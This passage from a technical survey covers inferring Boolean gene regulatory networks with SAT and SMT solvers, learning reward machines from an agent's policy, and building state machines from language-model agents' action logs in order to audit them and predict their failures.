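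They tried two repairs. If all 28 interactions were merely possible, consistent networks existed again, but two interactions supported by earlier experiments were disallowed. If all 28 were definite and the solver could add others, one new interaction was enough. The data were not enough to choose among the 12 candidates for it, though earlier studies had reported at least three of them.

A model of early heart development by Herrmann and colleagues reached the right final states but could not reproduce the order in which genes switched on and off. Removing interactions did not fix this, but adding three new ones did. Ten different sets of three worked, using eight new interactions between them. Yordanov and colleagues found evidence in the literature for six of the eight, though some of it concerned indirect effects. They searched for that evidence after seeing the solver's answer, so it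 is weaker support than a new experiment would give.

Yordanov and colleagues also compared RE:IN with caspo, a tool that allows any Boolean function as a rule, on a reduced version of the blood-cell problem. RE:IN found two smallest networks and caspo found 264, partly because caspo could not express some of the constraints. After they relaxed those constraints, RE:IN also found 264, but the two sets were not identical. They suspect that the remaining difference comes from RE:IN's restricted rules.

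### Allowing any monotone rule

Those restrictions exclude many plausible rules. A gene with three activators has nine monotone rules that use all three, including "B and (C or D)" and "at least two of the three". Of these, RE:IN's 18 conditions cover only "at least one" and "all". In Krumsiek's model, Gata1 and Fog1 switch Gata2 off only if both are present, while Pu.1 can do so alone. RE:IN has no rule that treats repressors differently in this way.

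*SMT with Uninterpreted Functions and Monotonicity Constraints in Systems Biology* (Huvar and Pastva, 2026) removes this limit. It represents each gene's rule as an uninterpreted function, about which the solver assumes only that the same inputs always give the same output. The solver then chooses outputs only for the input combinations that appear in the formula. This matters for genes with many regulators. Genes in the paper's tests have up to 76, and a truth table for 76 regulators has 2^76 rows.

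Extra constraints are needed to enforce monotonicity. Each one compares the outputs for two input combinations, as in the first section, where the output for 010 had to be 0 because the output for 011 was 0. Huvar and Pastva add one such comparison for every pair of input combinations in the formula, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of combinations. An earlier theorem of Sofronie-Stokkermans and Ihlemann shows that these comparisons are enough, because any outputs that satisfy them can be extended to a function that is monotone everywhere. A "lazy" version starts with no comparisons and adds only those that the solver's current answer violates.

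Huvar and Pastva tested their method on 8,381 problems from published Boolean models. The task was to find rules that produce given stable states. The lazy version solved all of them, each in under two minutes. BoNesis, a tool based on logic programming, solved 7,342 within ten minutes, or 8,248 with a cap on the complexity of the rules. AEON solved 5,605, but it always computes all solutions, which is a harder task. In another test with 308 genes, 2,570 known regulations and measurements from seven types of brain cell, their method solved each of 144 problems in under five seconds.

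About 60 per cent of those 144 problems had no solution, so the measurements contradicted the database of regulations even with every monotone rule permitted. For the others, the solver established only that some network fits. Seven stable states fill at most seven rows of each gene's truth table, so they leave the rule for a gene with dozens of regulators almost entirely undetermined. RE:IN's tests for required interactions and predictions need only a yes-or-no answer about whether some network fits, so they should work with the new encoding, although Huvar and Pastva did not try them. Their experiments used only stable states, and constraints on whole trajectories would make the formulas larger.

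### How many observations a network needs

In the late 1990s, Liang, Fuhrman and Somogyi found in simulations that they could recover a Boolean network from surprisingly few transitions, each consisting of a complete state and the state that follows it. In *Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns* (1999), Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara proved that if no gene has more than a fixed number K of regulators, the number of transitions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of genes.

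A short calculation shows why. Two different rules with at most K regulators each involve at most 2K genes between them, and they disagree for some on/off pattern of those genes. If the observed states contain every pattern of every group of 2K genes, they contradict every wrong rule. With K = 2, a group of four genes has 16 patterns, and a random state contains any given one with probability 1/16. Among 1,000 genes there are about 41 billion groups of four, with about 660 billion patterns in total. The chance that m random states all miss a particular pattern is (15/16)^m, which falls so fast that 500 states contain every pattern with more than 99 per cent probability. For a million genes, the same calculation gives about 925 states. The number of regulators matters more. With three per gene, 1,000 genes would need about 2,800 states.

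The number of observed states needed cannot grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of genes. If two genes have the same value in every observed state, we cannot tell from the data which of them regulates a third. A gene can have only 2^m different sequences of values across m states, so telling 1,000 genes apart takes at least ten states.

*Algorithms for Identifying Boolean Networks and Related Biological Networks* (Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara, 2000) later presented faster algorithms for networks with few regulators per gene. But the calculation above assumes random states, and an undisturbed cell does not visit states at random. *Synthesising Executable Gene Regulatory Networks from Single-cell Gene Expression Data* (Fisher, Köksal and colleagues, 2015) used measurements that destroy each cell, which gave thousands of snapshots but no record of what any cell did next. Its method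 connects every pair of observed states that differ in one gene and uses a solver to choose the direction of each connection along with the rules.

As a test, they listed the states that Krumsiek's blood-cell model can reach from the progenitor, without their order, and tried to recover the model. Only 214 of the 2,048 possible states are reachable, so the list gives no information about the rules' outputs in the other 1,834. The method recovered the original rule for every gene except one, but often as one of several candidates. For Fog1 and EKLF the rule was unique. For Gata2 the method returned six formulas, but four of them are the same function, so there were three different functions. For Pu.1 there were many more.

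Fisher and colleagues then applied the method to data on 33 genes in 3,934 cells from mouse embryos. Laboratory experiments by their collaborators confirmed some of the resulting predictions about blood development.

### Learning rules from state transitions

Learning from interpretation transition (LFIT), a related approach developed by Katsumi Inoue and colleagues in the 2010s, represents a Boolean network as a set of if-then rules and learns them from transitions. One version starts with a very specific rule for each transition after which the gene is on, then merges rules that differ in a single condition. The truth table in the first section has five known rows, with output 1 for 100 and 110, and 0 for 000, 001 and 011. The first two rows give "a and not b and not c" and "a and b and not c", which merge into "a and not c". Another version starts from the rule "always on" and adds conditions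 only where the data contradict it. For the same rows, it ends with two rules, "a" and "b and not c", either of which switches the output on.

Both results reproduce the five rows but differ on the other three. The first version sets the output to 0 unless the data show otherwise, and the second sets it to 1. With all transitions, both versions would produce the same function, but a network of 20 genes has over a million transitions, and experiments supply a small fraction of them.

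Neural versions of LFIT are meant to work better on partial data. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained a network whose units compute "and" and "or". Each weight of an "and" unit lies between −1 and 1. A positive weight means the corresponding gene probably has to be on for the rule to apply, and a negative weight means it probably has to be off. After training, an algorithm sets each of these weights to −1, 0 or 1 and deletes the unnecessary ones, so the network becomes a readable list of rules.

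They tested it on four published gene networks with known rules, including models of the mammalian and yeast cell cycles. With 16 per cent of all transitions, it predicted the next states with over 97 per cent accuracy on all four, and with 40 per cent it recovered the exact rules. For a network of ten genes, 40 per cent would be about 410 of the 1,024 transitions. The transitions came from simulated networks and had no noise, so they were much better data than a biologist has.

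The method also does not show whether other rules would fit. Perreault and colleagues give an example in which they trained the network to recognise from the final board of a tic-tac-toe game whether X had won. The network usually found the eight winning lines, but in one preliminary run with perfect accuracy it learned, for each diagonal, that X wins if there is no O on it. This is correct for every finished game, because any winning line of O's crosses both diagonals. On an empty board, however, the rule would wrongly count as a win for X.

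### Networks from whole transcriptomes

Recent work starts from transcriptomes, measurements of the activity of all genes at once. In *Data-driven inference of Boolean networks from transcriptomes to predict cellular differentiation*, Chevalier, Becker and colleagues (2025) used BoNesis to model how mouse blood stem cells develop into different cell types. They used other software to arrange the measured cells along a branching path and classify each gene as on, off or undetermined at the start, the forks and the ends. The networks had to be able to follow this path and could not have any other reachable stable states, a restriction that is not among RE:IN's basic constraints.

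The search began with a database of 2,777 regulations among 1,001 genes. BoNesis looked for networks in which as many genes as possible never change, since such genes can be removed. This left 39 genes and 137 interactions. Chevalier and colleagues then sampled 1,000 consistent networks of these genes. Twelve genes had the same rule in all of them, another twelve had two or three rules, and one gene, FOS, had 682.

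This is weaker evidence than one of RE:IN's proofs. A rule that is the same in 1,000 sampled networks may still differ in a network outside the sample, whereas an unsatisfiable formula proves that no such network exists. Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some kinds of network, though samples of 250 and 500 had already shown the same three broad groups. RE:IN could in principle test each of the twelve rules by searching for a consistent network without it, but its 20 rules might not include the right ones.

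Classifying genes as on or off adds another source of error. In a second study, Chevalier and colleagues used two classification methods on three replicates of an experiment with bone-marrow cells that become either fat or bone cells. The same method classified up to 29 genes as on in one replicate and off in another. A solver that has to reproduce every value exactly may then reject the correct network. The older "best-fit" approach in *On Learning Gene Regulatory Networks Under the Boolean Network Model* accepts some mismatches and looks for the rules with the smallest error. Chevalier and colleagues instead treated the six combinations of replicate and method as separate problems, sampled 264 networks for each, and looked for predictions that held across all of them.

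Chevalier and colleagues wanted to know which genes to switch on or off to turn fat cells into bone cells, and tested three of the predicted combinations in the laboratory, in what they call a preliminary validation. Of the genes that became more active in the treated cells, 57, 51 and 33 per cent respectively are also more active in bone cells than in fat cells. The first two percentages are far higher than chance would produce, but the third is not statistically significant. In all three tests, fewer than 2 per cent of the relevant genes responded, so the cells had become at most slightly more like bone cells.

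### Choosing the next perturbation

In most of the work so far, researchers ran the experiments first and then inferred the networks. But in *A System for Identifying Genetic Networks from Gene Expression Patterns*, Akutsu, Kuhara and colleagues (1998) were already looking for efficient strategies for identifying a network by disrupting some genes and overexpressing others. Such interventions can produce states that an undisturbed cell never reaches.

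*ABLE* (2026), short for Active Boolean Learning Engine, automates the choice. A neural network trained on synthetic data proposes a rule for a gene. A separate program, LiftCert, then checks whether the data determine the rule uniquely, given a list of the gene's regulators. If they do, it issues a certificate. Otherwise it abstains, and ABLE requests an input combination missing from the data as the next experiment.

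In the first section's example, a gene's regulators B and C are always on or off together, so ABLE would request the two missing combinations, in which only one of them is on. If nothing else is known about a rule, ABLE needs every row of its truth table, which is manageable for three regulators but not for twenty, where the table has over a million rows.

Given moderate amounts of starting data, ABLE certified every rule in a set of curated biological networks. The paper attributes this to the checking program and the choice of experiments rather than the design of the neural network. However, a certificate depends on the list of regulators. If the list omits a gene that stayed on in every experiment, the certified rule may fail when that gene switches off.

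The tests also used an idealised simulation in which ABLE could request any combination of on and off and always received the correct answer. Laboratory perturbations are less precise. When Chevalier and colleagues tried to silence two genes in their bone-marrow cells, the genes' activity fell by only 35 to 68 per cent. An experimenter testing the row in which a gene is off may therefore be observing a cell in which it is still partly on.

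## Inferring an agent's reward machine from part of its policy

So far, every observation has been an output of the unknown system, such as a string's label or a gene's value. But when we watch a robot or an animal carry out a task, we see only where it goes and what it does there. If it acts differently on two visits to the same place, it may be keeping track of an earlier event, and such differences can reveal the stages of its task.

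### A machine that pays rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward that depends only on the agent's position cannot describe the task "fetch coffee, then go to the office", because arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the agent already has coffee. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that can record whether the agent has coffee. It reads a label, such as "coffee" or "office", for every position the agent enters, and the label and the machine's current state determine its next state and the reward. We call the machine's states nodes to distinguish them from the agent's positions.

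Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, use an example with ten cells, which we can call T1 to T5 and B1 to B5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | | coffee | | | |
| B | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The agent earns a reward of 1 if it brings coffee to the office without entering an obstacle. The reward machine has four nodes: Empty, Carrying, Failed and Done. It starts in Empty, and "coffee" takes it to Carrying. An obstacle takes it from either of these nodes to Failed, and "office" takes it from Carrying to Done and gives a reward of 1. If the agent walks through T1, T2, T3, T4 and B4, the machine reads blank, coffee, blank, blank, office. It stays in Empty on the first label, moves to Carrying on the second, stays there for the next two, and moves to Done on the last, giving the reward.

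People originally wrote reward machines by hand, but *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* showed that an agent can learn one from its own experience. Most such methods rely on seeing the rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer the machine without seeing its nodes or the rewards. Their observer sees how the agent acts, and knows how the environment works and which label each position has. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

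### The prefix tree policy

The agent chooses its actions based on its position and the current node. The observer cannot see the node, so Shehab and colleagues use the history of labels instead. Their prefix tree policy, π(a | s, σ), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in position s after the label history σ. It covers every history that the environment allows and every position in which that history can end. The tree is like one built from a log of strings, but it holds action probabilities instead of "accept" or "reject".

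The observer receives only the depth-l restriction of this function, meaning its values for histories of at most l labels. An agent that always took the best action would never produce most of these histories. The method therefore assumes an agent that maximises its rewards plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Such an agent gives every action some probability, so in the long run it produces every history that the environment allows.

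### From different actions to different nodes

Suppose the agent in the coffee example sometimes starts in T1 and sometimes in T5. If it reaches T4 from T5, its history is "blank, blank", and it tends to go left towards the coffee. If it reaches T4 from T1 through T2, its history is "blank, coffee, blank, blank", and it tends to go down into the office. The position is the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour must come from the node, which means the two histories must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example, a term that elsewhere means a rejected string.

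Taking the same action does not prove that an agent is at the same node of its reward machine. In T1, the agent acts the same whether or not it already has coffee, because its route to the office passes the coffee.

The pairs then become constraints for a SAT solver. As in the formula for DFAs, a variable b(i,k,j) is true if label k leads from node i to node j, but here every node must have exactly one next node for each label. For each label, these variables form a matrix B_k with b(i,k,j) in row i and column j. The position of the single 1 in the vector

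v(σ) = B_kmᵀ … B_k2ᵀ B_k1ᵀ (1, 0, …, 0)ᵀ

then gives the node that the history σ = k1 k2 … km reaches from node 1. For each negative example (σ, σ′), the formula requires that v(σ) and v(σ′) have no 1 in the same place.

As in the search for a smallest DFA, the program starts with one node and adds more until a solution exists, up to a limit of u_max. A single negative example rules out a one-node machine. Once the transitions are known, the program looks for rewards that make the observed policy optimal, using a method from *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024). This step is also ambiguous, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

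### How deep the record has to be

At any depth, the learned machine reproduces the recorded action probabilities. It is guaranteed to give the right probabilities after longer histories only if the depth is at least |S| × u_max², where |S| is the number of positions and u_max is an upper bound on the number of nodes in the true machine.

This number comes from running the true machine and the learned machine side by side as the agent moves. There are at most |S| × u_max × u_max combinations of a position and a node from each machine. A longer history must pass through some combination twice, and we can cut out the loop in between without changing where the history ends. If the learned machine wrongly sent two long histories to the same node, cutting out their loops would leave two short histories with the same conflict. The solver's constraints would already have covered those short histories,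 so the solver could not have returned this machine.

A shallow record may leave out a whole stage of the task. In one of Shehab and colleagues' experiments, an agent patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D, and has to cross a hallway, H, between them. The shortest history after which it heads for D is AHBHC, which has five labels. If the record has depth 4, we can delete the stage where the agent heads for D from the true machine, let the label C loop on the previous stage, and still match every observation. The program will therefore return a machine with at most three nodes and no node for the walk to D. Without the hallway, the agent would reach this stage after the history ABC, so the depth needed depends on the layout of the rooms as well as the task.

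The guaranteed depth is usually far too large to use in practice. For the patrol example, with a grid of 16 cells and a four-node machine, it is 16 × 4² = 256 labels. The program can instead list all solutions for a shallower record. If they are all policy-equivalent, for example because they differ only in node names, a deeper record cannot change the answer. This check has to include machines as large as the bound allows, because even if only one three-node machine fits the record, a four-node machine that is not policy-equivalent to it may also fit.

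The main results were:

| Task | Positions | Depth | Negative examples | Solver time | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four adjoining rooms | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s | The true one, up to renaming |
| Stack three blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s | 2, both renamings of the true one |
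| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding a third | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s | Over 1,000 with four nodes, one with three (up to renaming) |

All four rows rely on the additional assumption that the time spent on a label makes no difference, so AAAB counts as AB. In the first task, the program also found the right machine without this assumption, but it had to handle 168,341 negative examples and took 6.97 seconds. The assumption would be wrong for a task such as pressing a button twice.

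### Machines that no policy can tell apart

In the last task, a robot has to stack its blocks in arrangement a and then b, without passing through d. If it succeeds, the true machine gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, the machine gives 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its rewards, so it acts at random and behaves the same way after success as after failure. A three-node machine uses the same node for both outcomes, but a four-node machine has a separate node for each, and the solver can divide the histories between them in many ways, which explains the thousand machines.

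The smaller machine can still explain why the robot tries to succeed, because it can give different rewards on transitions into the shared node. The experiments discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a single reward of 10 is worth as much as a reward of 1 at every step forever.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if the optimal agents for both have the same prefix tree policy. The method recovers the true machine only up to this equivalence, even from a record of unlimited depth. For instance, if the agent in the coffee example always starts in T1, it cannot reach the office without passing through the coffee or an obstacle. A machine that ignores coffee and rewards any arrival at the office without obstacles produces the same policy. This machine is also smaller, so the program would select it over the true one. A robot trained on it would behave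 correctly from T1, but would walk straight to the office without coffee if it started in T5.

### From exact probabilities to demonstrations

These experiments gave the solver exact action probabilities, and any difference between two probabilities produced a constraint. Probabilities estimated from a finite sample almost always differ a little, even after histories that lead to the same node. If the solver treated these chance differences as real, it would add nodes that the true reward machine does not have, much as wrong labels add extra states to an inferred DFA.

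The real differences can also be small. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, an action that brings an immediate reward of 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely as an otherwise equal action that brings none. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the published version, extends the results to demonstrations from an optimal policy and adds tests on a robotic arm with continuous positions and on data from experiments with mice. The mice, unlike the simulated agents, have no known true reward machine to compare the result with.

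### When the labels are unknown too

So far, the observer has also needed to know the label of every position. Verginis and colleagues study learners that see the rewards but get the labels from unreliable sensors. In their example, the sensors label both B4 and the cell above it "office". The learner then can't distinguish delivering the coffee from standing one cell away, and no reward machine that uses these labels can describe the task.

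*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses the solver to infer the labels together with the machine. The observer sees the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of positions, and the formula has an added variable for each combination of a position and a label. If two sequences end at the same position but the agent behaves differently there, they must still lead to different nodes, but the solver can now do this by changing the labels as well as the transitions. The sufficient depth is again |S| × u_max².

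The paper describes its framework as the first to learn both the labels and the machine from scratch using only such sequences. In a related setting, Baert, Leroux and Simoens had already learned a machine and the events that drive it from visual demonstrations, without predefined labels (*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, 2024).

In the four-room patrol, the new method recovered the machine and correctly grouped the 16 cells into rooms from a record of depth 9. It found 36 solutions, which differed only in names, with six ways to name the nodes and six to name the labels. In a warehouse task, where a robot carries goods between two cells and avoids a danger zone, it found 12 solutions, which again differed only in names. But the patrol record contained 382,000 sequences of positions and 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The solver received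 only a random sample of them, 5,000 for each final position.

### Choosing which histories to compare

Most of these comparisons are redundant, so the 2026 method can also choose what to observe. It starts with a shallow record and a sample of the machines that fit it. It then looks for two longer sequences that end in the same position. Ideally, half of the machines send these sequences to the same node and half send them to different nodes. The method obtains the agent's action probabilities after both sequences. If they differ, every machine that sends both sequences to the same node is wrong, and the solver adds the pair to its constraints. If they are the same, no machine is ruled out, because an agent may act the same in two different nodes.

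For the patrol, a record of depth 6 left 1,152 solutions. The program then queried at most 250 pairs per additional step of depth. When it compared 200 candidate machines at a time, it found the true machine by depth 13 in 29 of 30 runs, and with 100 candidates it did so in 25 of 30. Choosing the pairs at random left 378 solutions on average. The warehouse task started with more than 150,000 solutions at depth 3. All 15 runs with 100 candidates succeeded by depth 12, whereas random choice had made little progress by depth 20.

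The active version needed 0.15 gigabytes for the patrol's negative examples. It took 3,545 seconds in total, including 2,350 to solve the initial record, while the exhaustive version took 7,186. The program stops early only when a single machine remains, up to renaming, so in a task like the block stacking with two indistinguishable outcomes, it might keep making queries even though all the remaining machines give the same policy.

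As with ABLE's gene experiments, these queries are idealised. The program received exact probabilities for any sequence it chose. An experimenter working with a physical robot that sometimes slips would have to lead it through the same long sequence many times, and could not always make it follow the sequence.

### Agents that do not act optimally

Both methods assume that the agent acts optimally, but much of the inference does not depend on this. Because the agent's actions depend only on its position and node, two histories that lead to different actions in the same position must end in different nodes. The argument for the sufficient depth uses the same fact. If a robot always takes a needlessly long route to the office, the solver can still recover how its memory changes. The result then describes the robot's control logic, like the memory machines that researchers have extracted from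 game-playing agents, and may not match the rewards of the task.

The two can differ in either direction. Suppose a robot has learned to stop at a window on every second trip, although this earns no reward. The solver needs extra nodes to separate odd trips from even ones, and an observer who believes the robot is optimal will conclude that the rewards also alternate. If another robot never learned that coffee matters, it acts the same with and without coffee, so its behaviour contains no evidence of that stage of the task.

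The final search for rewards is a partial check on the assumptions. A reward machine's rewards can depend only on the node and the label, so many policies are not exactly optimal under any choice of rewards. A failed search therefore shows that something is wrong with the assumptions, but a successful one doesn't rule out an agent that performs poorly on its real task and happens to look optimal for a different one. The 2026 paper's method infers only the labels and transitions and leaves the rewards to the earlier method, so it does not include this check.

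Some agents also violate the weaker assumption of a fixed, finite memory. For example, a robot might have a 10 per cent chance at each step of forgetting that it is carrying coffee. Its average behaviour in T4 depends on how long ago it picked up the coffee, so each delay may seem to require its own node. As the record gets deeper, the solver will return more nodes until it reaches the upper bound and finds no solution. If the solver also assumes that the time spent on a label makes no difference, it may find no solution with any number of nodes.

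Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any method of this kind needs a model of how behaviour depends on rewards, and that no simple model can fully capture this for humans. Even a perfectly rational agent can mislead an observer if it sees less than the observer does. Shehab and colleagues note that an agent may need memory to follow the stages of a task or to make up for what it cannot currently see. A robot that remembers which corridor was blocked this morning will act differently in the same place on different days, and an observer who assumes the robot sees everything will mistake this memory for a stage of its task.

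## Building state machines from the action logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching or editing a file, and adds the results to the model's next input. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the input, ends the run and logs every message. These logs are easy to collect, but they don't contain the exact action probabilities that the reward-machine methods relied on. They also record only what the agent did, and Gold's result implies that such positive examples alone cannot identify an arbitrary finite-state machine, so a method for inferring one has to add assumptions.

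*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's last logged activity as its state. The paper proposes using the resulting state machines to audit and monitor agents. Four of its seven authors work at Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software.

### From messages to states

The first step replaces each message with a symbol from a short list of activities. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is usually the tool's name. Otherwise, the symbol may record only the message's author and content type. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, Cho and colleagues sort 175 different commands into a few categories such as "search", "edit" and "execute", and end up with 24 symbols.

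The second step arranges the sequences as a prefix tree. Suppose the log contains the run "user, search, edit, search, execute". Its tree is a chain of six nodes, the root and one node for each symbol. The third step merges all nodes reached by the same activity, so the two search nodes become one state:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | User |
| User | Search |
| Search | Edit, Execute |
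| Edit | Search |
| Execute | none |

The merge creates a loop between Search and Edit, so the machine also accepts runs with ten edits or none. On a full log, a filter then removes every transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Exactly one activity leads to each node other than the root, so the machine always has one state per activity plus a start state. A log of a few thousand rolls of a 24-sided die would produce 25 states. The machines are therefore small because the list of activities is short, not because of anything discovered about the agents. Nor are the identical state counts across five random splits of the data a discovery about the agents, since the counts must match whenever every activity appears in the training part.

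Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is classical. In process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from event logs, it is called a directly-follows graph, and *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) defines it as a record of which activities can directly succeed each other. We could draw it without a prefix tree, by listing all pairs of neighbouring symbols in the log. Two histories share a state in this graph if they end in the same activity, whatever comes next, whereas under the Myhill–Nerode theorem they share a state only if they have the same possible futures.

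### Replay fitness and rival algorithms

Cho and colleagues built machines for twelve public datasets of runs by agents that write code, browse websites, operate computers and serve customers. The machines have 7 to 43 states. They tested the machines by replaying held-out runs. The replay fitness of a run is the share of its symbols for which the machine has a matching transition. In the example above, "user, search, edit, edit" has a fitness of 3/4, because no transition leads from Edit to Edit. The average fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

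High fitness is easy to achieve, however, because a machine with a single state that accepts everything scores 1.000. Evidence-driven state merging returned exactly this machine, because it needs rejected strings to prevent merges and the logs contain none. Cho and colleagues therefore tested what their machines reject. On the eight main datasets, the machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9 per cent of shuffled runs. This is a fairly weak test for long runs. The SWE-agent machine has only 51 of 600 possible transitions, so a long random sequence almost certainly contains a forbidden one. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single step from runs of a telecom support agent, that agent's machine still accepted 39 per cent of the altered runs.

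They also compared the number of states with two older algorithms:

| Dataset | Last-activity machine | Alergia | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 35 | 59,510 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 | 149 | 382 |
| AgentNet (desktop use) | 25 | 45 | 62,495 |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 43 | 75 | 63,897 |

RPNI is another state-merging algorithm that needs rejected strings. Cho and colleagues gave it none and stopped it after two minutes, when most of the prefix tree was still unmerged. Their claim that their machines are up to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's is therefore weak evidence about either method.

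Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, is a fairer comparison because it needs only positive examples. It merges two nodes of the prefix tree if the same activities follow them about equally often, and then applies the same test to their children. If an activity follows the first node in a fraction f₁ of n₁ visits and the second in a fraction f₂ of n₂ visits, the nodes count as different when

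|f₁ − f₂| > √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

With ε = 0.005, the value Cho and colleagues used, the first factor is about 1.73. Suppose that "edit" follows one search node 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, a difference of 20 percentage points. With 100 visits to each node, the threshold is 35 points, so Alergia merges them. With 10,000 visits to each, the threshold is 3.5 points, so Alergia keeps them separate.

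Cho and colleagues count Alergia's extra states as a disadvantage, since both methods replay runs equally well. But when Alergia keeps two nodes with the same last activity apart, the reason is usually that what follows depends on something earlier in the run. Its 149 states for WebArena suggest that 25 are too few to describe these runs. This dependence need not come from memory inside the agent, because a log that mixes shopping tasks with map searches would also produce it.

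### How many runs are enough

The method needs to have seen every transition that the agent can make. Suppose there are r transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p. The chance that N independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is less than e^(−pN). The chance that they miss any of the r transitions is then at most r × e^(−pN). For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues take r = 51 and p = 0.01. To keep the chance of a gap below 5 per cent, N must be at least

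100 × ln(51 / 0.05) ≈ 693 runs.

This calculation leaves out the filter, which deletes most transitions seen only once. If each transition occurs at most once per run, it takes about 920 runs to see every one at least twice.

The value of p also seems too high for this agent. New commands kept appearing until Cho and colleagues had added 1,200 runs, which would be very unlikely if every transition had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each run. With p = 0.001, the bound rises to about 6,930 runs. Even when the bound holds, it guarantees only a complete list of neighbouring pairs, so the machine could still lack the agent's longer-range rules.

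### Predicting failures and next actions

Cho and colleagues used the machines to predict which runs would fail. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Replay fitness alone was no better than guessing, because they built each machine from both failed and successful runs, so it replays both kinds almost perfectly. A classifier that also used information about each state, such as the number of visits, message lengths and error rates, scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on nine datasets, with the highest score for the telecom agent.

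Much of this information is available without a state machine. The number of visits to a state is the number of times the activity occurred, and message lengths come from the text that the first step discards. On the telecom data, a small neural network that received only activity counts, run length and entropy scored 0.962 in cross-validation. With the machine's features, it scored 0.969. The gain was larger on some other datasets, such as AgentNet, where the score rose from 0.878 to 0.920.

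A simpler monitor checks a run in progress and raises an alarm when the agent appears to be stuck in a loop. Of the SWE-agent runs it flagged, 85.9 per cent failed, but so did 84.3 per cent of all runs in the dataset.

For predicting the next activity, the machine is equivalent to a table of how often one activity follows another. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini these frequencies and some common continuations, it correctly predicted a retail support agent's next step 65.1 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 52.9 per cent with workflows extracted by an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory, and 52.2 per cent with a description of the full machine, so the improvement came from presenting the relevant frequencies rather than the whole graph.

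### One machine for four language models

The tau2-bench datasets contain customer-service runs by four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of three domains, a single state machine replayed all four models' runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues infer that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the language model does.

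But they built this machine from the pooled runs of all four models. Before filtering, it contains every transition that any model made in the training data, so it would replay all the training runs even if the models had nothing in common. A more informative test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's on it. The average fitness in this test was 0.962 for airline support, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models do mostly use the same transitions.

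However, the harness or the customer, rather than the model, determines many of these transitions. The harness returns the tool's output after a tool call, and the customer replies after a message from the model. In the retail data, a tool response followed every request for order details, as it would with any model connected to this harness.

Where the model has a choice, replay fitness ignores how often it takes each option. Suppose one model checks a booking before cancelling it in 99 per cent of cases, and another does so in 1 per cent. In a large log, both models make both transitions, so their state machines are identical, although the difference would matter to a company deploying one of them. The models in tau2-bench differed in such frequencies. A failure predictor trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the others. *Reproducible Social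 Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) preserves such differences by estimating transition probabilities in a separate chain for each underlying model.

The tau2-bench comparison also varies only the language model, so it cannot show whether the harness matters more. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared several harnesses as well as models, and found that each harness had typical failures, such as idling until time ran out, that recurred with different models. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to a factor of 40, while success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. These results support Cho and colleagues' view for coding agents. But according to *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a large study by Mehtiyev and Assunção found that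 the behavioural differences between harnesses change from one generation of models to the next, so the effect of a harness depends partly on the model.

Other researchers use action sequences to tell agents apart. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) ranks the pairs of consecutive actions that best distinguish ten coding agents, but these agents differ in both harness and model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tests whether a classifier can identify the language model when the browser harness is fixed. It cautions that even then, a fingerprint is specific to the combination of model and harness. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) also records how a coding agent responds to feedback from its tools, which a list of action pairs leaves out.

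### What the last action leaves out

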